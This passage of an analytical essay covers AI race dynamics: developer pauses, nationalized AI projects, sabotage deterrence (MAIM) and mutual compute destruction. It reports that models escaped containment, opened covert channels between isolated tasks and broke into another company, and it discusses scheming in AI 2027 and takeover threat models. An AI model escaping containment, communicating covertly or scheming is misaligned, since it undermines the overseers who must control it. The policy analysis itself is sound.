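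OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a move to offline training and a campaign in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. By November OpenAI could stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

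Under a rule from August, when OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Faced with ambiguous evidence, the leaders in *AI 2027* do the reverse and continue unless somebody proves that Agent-4 is scheming.

The rule covers a single run and a breach that investigators can check in system records. Withdrawing a company's best model because of what it might be planning would be a much bigger step, and half an hour would not be enough to settle whether the suspicion was right. If a monitor raises many false alarms, staff could also learn to dismiss them quickly.

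### Amodei's case for slowing down

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how often the pressure determines what a company does with a model it suspects is misaligned.

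Anthropic's position changed within weeks of its August statement. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers had to improve AI more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents as misaligned as those in July, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

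Amodei also warned against dismissing the break-in because nobody was hurt or because it happened at another company. People growing used to warnings would likely make these excuses. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every developer to act as if the July attack had been its own.

His plan had three parts. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic committed only to the first, which did not depend on anyone else.

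At about the same time, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The rivalry explanation predicts that a company would want its rivals to stop too. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had closed its $200 subscription to new customers. When chips are scarce, a pause in training may free some of them for paying users, making the pause less of a sacrifice.

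On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, a six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

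The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, based on the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so much of the work that improves models does too. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

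Another of Anthropic's pledges might matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of wide ranges, and the group itself wants a far longer slowdown.

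Investors did not seem to mind the pledge. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the shares would probably have fallen if investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the pledge.

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's willingness to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job, but just asserts it. If Mowshowitz is right, wishful thinking could keep Anthropic building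 AI even if it worried less about China.

### Whether the pauses count against the scenarios

On an optimistic reading, the scenarios underrate developers, because real developers have stopped. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain responds to its safety team's warnings with quick fixes and continues at almost full speed. By contrast, OpenAI halted important training twice in three months, the first time while Anthropic was refusing to pause. Anthropic later delayed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. Neither company had a comfortable lead over its American rivals, so a narrow lead doesn't make pausing impossible.

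On the other reading, the pauses were short and carried little competitive risk. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and its second less than five, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and other work continued. American companies remained months ahead of China throughout. OpenAI was also responding to clear incidents, since its agents had broken into another company and a model had reached the internet. Agent-4 has done nothing so obvious when the committee votes, and switching it off would erase the whole lead over a foreign rival.

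The pauses show that a company in a race can stop. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to private, inconclusive signs that its best model is misaligned, which is the decision that determines how *AI 2027* ends.

A harder test of the scenarios would be a developer that finds troubling but inconclusive evidence of misalignment internally, writes down what it needs to learn before using the model again, and then sees a rival overtake it. If the developer kept the model switched off until it had learned those things, the scenarios would be too pessimistic about how racing affects the response to warning signs. If it relaxed that requirement soon after the rival's launch, they would look about right.

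The timing of a restart would also help to identify the developer's motive. A restart soon after a rival's launch would suggest competitive pressure, while one after an informative new test would suggest that the developer had been waiting for better evidence. If people had only grown tired of waiting, habit or hope would be a more likely explanation. Outsiders can rarely see what led to a restart, but the embedded evaluators who have begun working with Anthropic might, if they record what the company's leaders know on the day they decide.

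## Nationalized and merged AI projects

An American company that pauses loses ground to other American companies long before it loses its lead over China. A government could remove this domestic competition by creating a *consolidated project*, a single national AI effort that it owns, forms by merging companies, or closely directs. Supporters think such a project would have more time for safety and better protection from spies. Critics expect it to be a small, secretive group whose leaders care most about beating China.

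### From contracts to ownership

A government can take control by degrees. The first two forms of control in this table leave competing companies in place.

| Form of control | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and clearances | Conditions on what it buys and on who works on it | OpenBrain's Pentagon contract in *AI 2027* |
| Joint committee | A share in a company's main decisions | OpenBrain's Oversight Committee |
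| Forced transfer of computing power | A say in which company gets the chips | The White House's contingency plan in *AI 2027* |
| Merger | One project in place of several, perhaps still in private hands | Chinese companies in *AI 2027*, Plan B in *AI 2040* |
| Full nationalization | Ownership and command | The Manhattan Project |

In *AI 2027*, a staffer gives the President a memo in February 2027 with options that range from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers from the technology industry say nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. By August the White House is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees and has a plan to seize the data centres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In October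 the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off after employees protest.

The plan to seize data centres relies on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a President might be able to use the Act to bring all AGI development under direct government control, because it lets the government control the distribution of supplies and make companies accept defence contracts.

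In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 that companies join more or less voluntarily. Their relationship to the Pentagon would be like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the President directly runs a merged AI project.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends the opposite. In its preferred Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. One reader of the project's launch post objected that American voters might demand nationalization anyway, because AI companies are unpopular and a candidate who promised to seize them could win more support than one with a more complicated plan. If so, nationalization could happen for reasons that have little to do with China or safety.

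### How a merger could make AI safer

The case for consolidation assumes that a merger would end racing at home, lengthen the lead over China and make theft harder, and that the merged project would use the extra time for safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the likely effects of consolidation and finds most of them uncertain.

They accept that one project would probably mean less domestic racing, but perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition also gives companies a reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. The claim that a merger would reduce racing is most convincing when a careful leader has a careless competitor close behind. Suppose a careless American company is one month behind the leader and China is six months behind.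 The leader can pause for only a month without being overtaken, but it could pause for six if the government absorbed the careless company. A rule that made every American company pause would also allow a six-month pause, without a merger.

Pooling American chips should speed up American research, which lengthens the American lead if China's pace stays the same. In an invented example, the United States needs 12 more months to build superintelligence and China needs 14. A merger that makes American work 50% faster cuts the 12 months to eight, so the project could wait almost six months and still finish first. But if China merges its companies in response and also speeds up by 50%, the lead shrinks to about 40 days. A Chinese speed-up of 40% would keep the lead at its original two months, and superintelligence would arrive four months sooner.

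Forethought also says the American speed-up might be disappointing, because a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and because China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A merger seems likely to improve security, since a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But the project would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. Forethought's researchers therefore expect a merger to do more to keep models away from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Some weaknesses would remain whoever was in charge. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise.

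Even if a merger did all this, someone would still have to decide to use the lead for safety. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States combines its leading projects and brings in outside alignment researchers, and people keep control of AI. But the committee votes to slow down before the merger, so the merger gives more time to leaders who are already cautious. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called this ending a "terrifying path" and warned against aiming for it.

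### What secrecy would cost

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo sets out the main objection to a closed project. He expects AGI's developers to hide it for months because they fear public anger, competitors and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the newest models were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. The executives and officials might have to choose, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money on a less powerful model whose thoughts people could perhaps read.

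Government involvement could make it harder to raise the alarm. A President who learns about a secret project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knows about it and wants to keep it from China is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee exists partly because somebody leaked the safety team's memo. If the project had been better at preventing leaks, the committee's vote on whether to slow down might never have happened.

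Outside reviewers also make it more likely that somebody notices a problem. If each reviewer independently had a 2% chance of finding a fatal flaw, 30 reviewers would find it about 45% of the time, and 300 would almost always find it. Colleagues in a closed project tend to miss the same problems, so 30 insiders would probably do worse than 30 independent reviewers.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their safety arguments and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test the models they use internally, without giving anyone a copy. He used to think that openness would intensify the race, but he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects China to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. The first assumption is doubtful. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, news of an American breakthrough could persuade it to start.

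Secrecy also gives more influence to people with security clearances, many of whom have spent their careers on foreign threats. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon in August 2027 to plan the bombing of Chinese data centres as a last resort, and asks a much smaller group of officials to plan for an AI that goes rogue. Even the story's intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI would ally itself with a foreign adversary. This scenario is plausible but invented, and a real security agency might take misalignment seriously because it is used to looking for traitors.

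### Provoking China and concentrating power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting it first. If progress is fast enough to create that advantage, there may be too little time to learn how to control the AI. And if the project succeeds, the people who run it may be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

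The argument is strongest against an openly announced project. China could dismiss a company's new model as just a product, but would find it hard to misread a presidential order to build superintelligence first. A project that the United States designed mainly to prevent accidents, and allowed China to inspect, might be less provocative.

Forethought's researchers consider a merger "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, although they stress that they are very unsure. Competing companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and must sell their best models to keep their customers. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It could also more easily build AI with a secret loyalty to one person, because fewer independent experts could notice. Congress could limit the project's powers and let other companies sell access to its models. But the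 project would follow these rules only as long as the government enforced them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence would answer to hardly anybody, while a President has to deal with courts, Congress and elections. This is a good reason to prefer a public monopoly to a private one, but a weaker reason to replace several companies with a public monopoly.

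### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a consolidated AI project, though Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project's safety record is mixed.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not. In 1946 *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a fuller secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, reached the same conclusion but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex. By then the United States had exploded several bombs. The small group of physicists was right, and secrecy did not stop them from raising the question. However, they could use well-understood laws of physics, whereas Kokotajlo expects similar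 arguments about AGI to involve "fewer calculations and more speculation".

The project took more risks with fallout. Before the first test in New Mexico in July 1945, the army prepared to evacuate people who lived nearby. Monitors later found high radiation levels near some homes, but the army evacuated nobody. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded, so the residents did not know about the risk and could not object to it.

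The Manhattan Project also continued after Allied intelligence indicated by late 1944 that Germany, its original rival, had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that security officers suspected him of spying and told him not to discuss his reasons with colleagues. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused publicly stated surrender terms, but the petition never reached him. This is fairly good evidence that a secret project can continue after its reason for hurrying is gone and can keep dissent from reaching the people in charge. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so the case doesn't show what a peacetime project with a long lead would do.

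Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", a phrase Rendall and colleagues quote. The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, but it did not ask the government to take over or merge any companies. Its goal was to get to AGI first, and it set no conditions for alignment.

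### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning it, as the Pentagon did in a 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

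On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

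The dispute was about how the military could use a model that worked as intended. It is therefore evidence that defence officials resist limits set by a developer, but only weak evidence of how they would respond to signs of scheming.

The appeals court's reasoning is more relevant to misalignment. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that can change a system it depends on, but a developer needs the same ability to correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be misaligned. If the government removed that ability from the developer, someone else would need to have it.

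The case also shows that a nationalized project would lose a private company's ability to contest the government's demands. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, explain its refusal in public and go to court. Researchers in a government laboratory could resign, but they would have no company to challenge the terms in court for them.

### Steps towards state direction in 2026

In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

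Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It has four members, led by Jay Clayton (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with technology companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and public-interest groups (The News International, *‘Super Intelligence Force’*, 2026). That gives it much less power than the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which can decide whether OpenBrain keeps using a model.

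The force's purpose fits the critics' fear that officials will put competing with the rival first, but its first meeting supports that fear less well. The members commissioned a report on AI risks that covers control of the models as well as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Such a system could alert the government to warning signs without relying on a leak, although companies may be reluctant to report problems to the department that blacklisted one of them.

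The Chinese government directs its AI industry more openly, but mostly towards wide use. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it told industries across the economy to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power by mid-2026. Neither government is publicly known to have merged its leading developers.

### When a longer lead goes to safety

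A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for safety. In *AI 2027*, the Americans do not. The AI Futures Project expects a similar outcome in reality, where it thinks the winner of the race will have little lead and will not slow down alone to reduce the risk.

The leaders of a consolidated project would have to believe that misalignment is a serious danger before they would pause. Forethought's researchers point out that acting on that belief could be harder in a project that exists to beat China, because any pause would look like a failure of its mission. A government that created the project to prevent accidents would find a pause easier to defend.

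The lead would also have to be secure. A six-month lead is of little use if spies can quickly steal the model, or if the project's leaders believe spies can. The lead must be measured from the nearest developer that would not stop. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless competitor allows, and use the time to study AI that is close to superintelligence. Such a pause requires trust between the companies or a law that binds them, but not a merger.

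Somebody has to be able to insist on a pause in training when the project's leaders would rather continue. In the law creating the project, Congress could specify what evidence would stop training and leave the decision to restart with people who would not be blamed for losing to China. Without access to the models and technical staff of their own, those people would have to rely on the project's account of whether its AI was safe.

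## Threats of sabotage between rival AI projects

A foreign rival could also demand a pause by threatening to sabotage a project that goes too far. Scenarios in which a race ends in an AI takeover have to assume that such threats fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that they could work, and calls the arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

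### How MAIM should work

If the United States were about to build superintelligence, China would have a reason to stop the project whether or not the United States could control the AI. If the United States kept control, it might invent weapons that make China's nuclear missiles useless, and China could not rely on an American promise never to use them. If it lost control, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would have to act before the project succeeded. The United States would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

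The attacks would start small and grow:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Agents secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. Hackers attack it openly.
4. Missiles or drones destroy data centres and power stations.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each step gives the target a chance to back down before the next. If the threat works, nobody escalates far, because a government has little reason to spend heavily on a project it expects its rivals to wreck.

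The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM relies on prevention. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They regard a bid for total dominance through superintelligence as the aggression, and sabotaging that bid as self-defence.

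Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will threaten each other's AI projects by default, and they want governments to make those threats more predictable through talks, inspections and an agreed order of escalation. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. One possible answer is that neither government thinks its rival is close enough to superintelligence.

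In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true if the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it is 60% likely to carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States is then 60% likely to back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in them, since raising each by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

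### What the threat needs

For the threat to restrain a race without starting a war, several things have to be true:

- Each side can see how close the other is.
- Both know roughly what would provoke an attack.
- An attack would set the project back far enough to matter.
- The target believes that its rival would really attack.
- An attack would not grow into a general war.

Judging a rival's progress is harder than counting its chips. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made it cheap to build. A government that watched only data centres could miss such an advance. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence,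 and attack needlessly.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that inspections would reduce them. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM makes matters worse, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to attack anyone who crosses a red line, but without inspections they can't tell who has crossed it.

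Hendrycks suggests a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to respond, and that a developer could approach the line in small steps. If AI did 60% of a company's research in spring and 80% by autumn, no single day's progress would justify a missile strike. The developer could even cross the line unintentionally, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

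Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could provoke a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas governments might argue for months about how much of a company's research is automated. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Those activities are easier to detect, but banning them would also delay many of AI's benefits.

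For the threat to work, the damage has to last. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, so they can often restart after sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more vulnerable because its largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and because states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

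**Willingness to attack** depends on the kind of attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Wildeford doubts that sabotage would be as dependable a threat as nuclear retaliation. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two also question whether governments have the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that retaliation is the wrong standard for a policy of prevention. Their response is convincing for hacking, but much less so for bombing a nuclear power. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might think it was bluffing.

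It is hard to make an attack both limited and effective. A government can disrupt a training run without much risk of war, but this may delay its rival by only weeks. Missiles would set the rival back much further, but killing people on its territory invites retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better defences make covert sabotage and hacking useless, only the threat of missiles will remain, and they consider that dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

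Bad information makes escalation more likely. Arnold describes how two governments could go to war because each suspects that the other is about to attack its project and decides to strike first. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

### If detection takes four months

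How much the threat of sabotage still restrains a rival's AI project depends on how quickly a state notices that the rival has crossed the line. Suppose the state takes four months to notice, then immediately destroys enough chips to stop the work for six months. Copies of the models and algorithms survive elsewhere, so the project later resumes where it left off. The state again takes four months to notice, then attacks again.

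The project now works four months in every ten. The table shows how long it would take to reach superintelligence and how much faster detection would help.

| Working time the project needs | Total time if detection takes four months | Total time if detection takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 78 months |

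With a four-month lag before the first attack, sabotage doubles the time a slow project needs but doesn't delay a fast one that finishes in three months. Making each attack twice as damaging wouldn't delay the fast project either. Halving the lag to two months would increase the fast project's completion time from three months to nine.

In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses people at all AI research in August and becomes superintelligent in December, so an attacker that took four months to notice the first milestone would act just too late. If the red line were instead AI surpassing the best human coders, which happens in March, the same attacker could strike in July, five months before superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, but the low end of that range is uncomfortably close to the four-month lag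 in this example.

The example also shows why Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They point out that halting a project sets a state back about as much as having a rival sabotage it. In the example, a state that crosses the line has gained four months of progress by the end of the tenth month, while one that obeyed has gained none. The attack delays the offender but leaves it no worse off than if it had obeyed.

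An attack that erased progress would be a better deterrent. If it wiped out six months of work, a project that crossed the line to gain four months would end up two months behind where it started. Crossing the line would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was below 67%. But a project that escaped attack could keep going and gain far more, so an attack might have to be nearly certain to deter projects from crossing.

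Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They say the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money and time on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring each warning. On this view, MAIM needs only to slow the race and push developers towards less dangerous methods. This is more plausible than the claim that MAIM would prevent superintelligence, but it makes MAIM's value depend on how people use the extra time.

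### Why sabotage fails in *AI 2027*

The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* fail because China has gathered 40% of its AI computing power at one site, cut off from outside networks and divided internally so that few people know everything. That leaves bombing, which the Pentagon plans but never carries out. This is close to the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, although in the story it restrains the armies but not the AI projects.

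China has more reason than the United States to sabotage its rival because it is behind, and its spies throughout OpenBrain let it see what is happening. But those spies also let it steal the model, which brings China closer to the lead without slowing either country down. Delaney gives this as a reason to doubt MAIM, because a country that expects to copy the leader has less need to attack. The argument is weaker late in an intelligence explosion, when the leader may have better security and China may lack the chips to make good use of a stolen model.

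### Data centres that the other side can destroy

In *AI 2040*'s Plan B, sabotage pushes both sides towards war. The recommended Plan A instead uses the threat of destruction to protect an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries forbid runaway intelligence explosions and make their AI research public, but they keep building data centres. The danger is that the extra chips would let them reach superintelligence faster if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of two countries that are a year from superintelligence in 2029 but have so many more chips by 2033 that they might need only a month.

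The AI Futures Project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. It recommends two methods, partly in case one fails. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. If troops approached, the operators would probably destroy the chips themselves. Other countries could host the data centres instead, and some might welcome the money and influence.

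This design meets several of the conditions that are hard to meet under MAIM. Anyone could read records of the research as it happened, so detection should take much less than four months. Destroying chips abroad should also carry less risk of war than firing missiles at Virginia. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimates that inspectors could trace at least 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

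In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that these safeguards would have to work extremely fast. Under the plan, the world's AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would therefore last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even a few days spent confirming a violation or arguing about how to respond could be too long.

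Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Fear of retaliation discourages a first strike in a nuclear standoff, but under Plan A the first strike is the punishment for breaking the deal, so the same fear discourages countries from punishing a violator. Suppose the United States starts an intelligence explosion in 2040. If China destroys the American data centres, the United States will destroy China's in return. The Americans may have copied their improved models elsewhere, and both countries would fall back on older chips they had kept in storage. China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth of America's.

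Destroying the data centres might not be enough, because billions of robots could soon rebuild them. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A government might well accept a 10% chance of AI takeover to avoid a guaranteed loss on that scale.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost is meant to stop countries from destroying each other's data centres over a tariff. He expects them to use ordinary diplomacy against lesser dangers and to destroy chips only when they fear something worse. He admits that a new president might call the others' bluff and that the regulators who judge the danger might be wrong. Even so, he thinks the plan would leave the world safer, because people would have had several more years to study alignment and criticise developers' safety arguments.

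Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the attack without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and the plan would rely on AI to control weapons before anyone had fully solved alignment. He also proposes to stop building data centres and let algorithms improve slowly instead. If that agreement broke down, progress could still speed up at once, but less than under Plan A, because developers would not have a large stock of new chips ready. Kokotajlo is sympathetic, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra computing power could make safer, less efficient designs practical.

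A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling a dispute before they use the switch. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but a dangerous experiment may be visible only to experts who disagree about it. Leaders might also use the switch for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' data centres. One of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system, but that public research and mutual vulnerability would already be a significant improvement.

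### Slower or more secret?

A government whose AI project is threatened with sabotage can slow the project down or make it harder to find and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise the first response, arguing that if each side holds the other back, both develop AI more slowly. This seems plausible while frontier AI requires enormous data centres, because they are hard to hide and protecting them takes time that a racing state would rather spend on research.

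Arnold expects the threat of sabotage to increase secrecy. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hunt for spies and spread false reports that understate its progress. Its rival then has worse evidence when deciding whether to attack. Secrecy also excludes outside reviewers who might notice that a project's model is misaligned. The threat could therefore give projects a few extra months but make each month less useful for safety.

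Security creates a similar conflict. Delaney says that people who want MAIM to work might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that states could keep watching and disrupting each other's projects. But weak security also helps spies steal models, which reduces the leader's lead. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline in 2026 to contain its own models rather than to keep out rivals, but the same step would also make remote sabotage harder.

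Some RAND researchers instead propose making AI projects less vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War and recommend making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country that could survive a rival's first success would have less reason to attack early. But if neither side could stop the other's project, each would depend on the other's willingness to pause.

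## Tabletop exercises and strategy games

Researchers ask people to role-play the decision whether to pause a project close to superintelligence, because no government has yet had to make it. In a *tabletop exercise*, players take the roles of companies, governments or AI systems and choose their actions turn by turn, while a facilitator works out the consequences.

### How the games work

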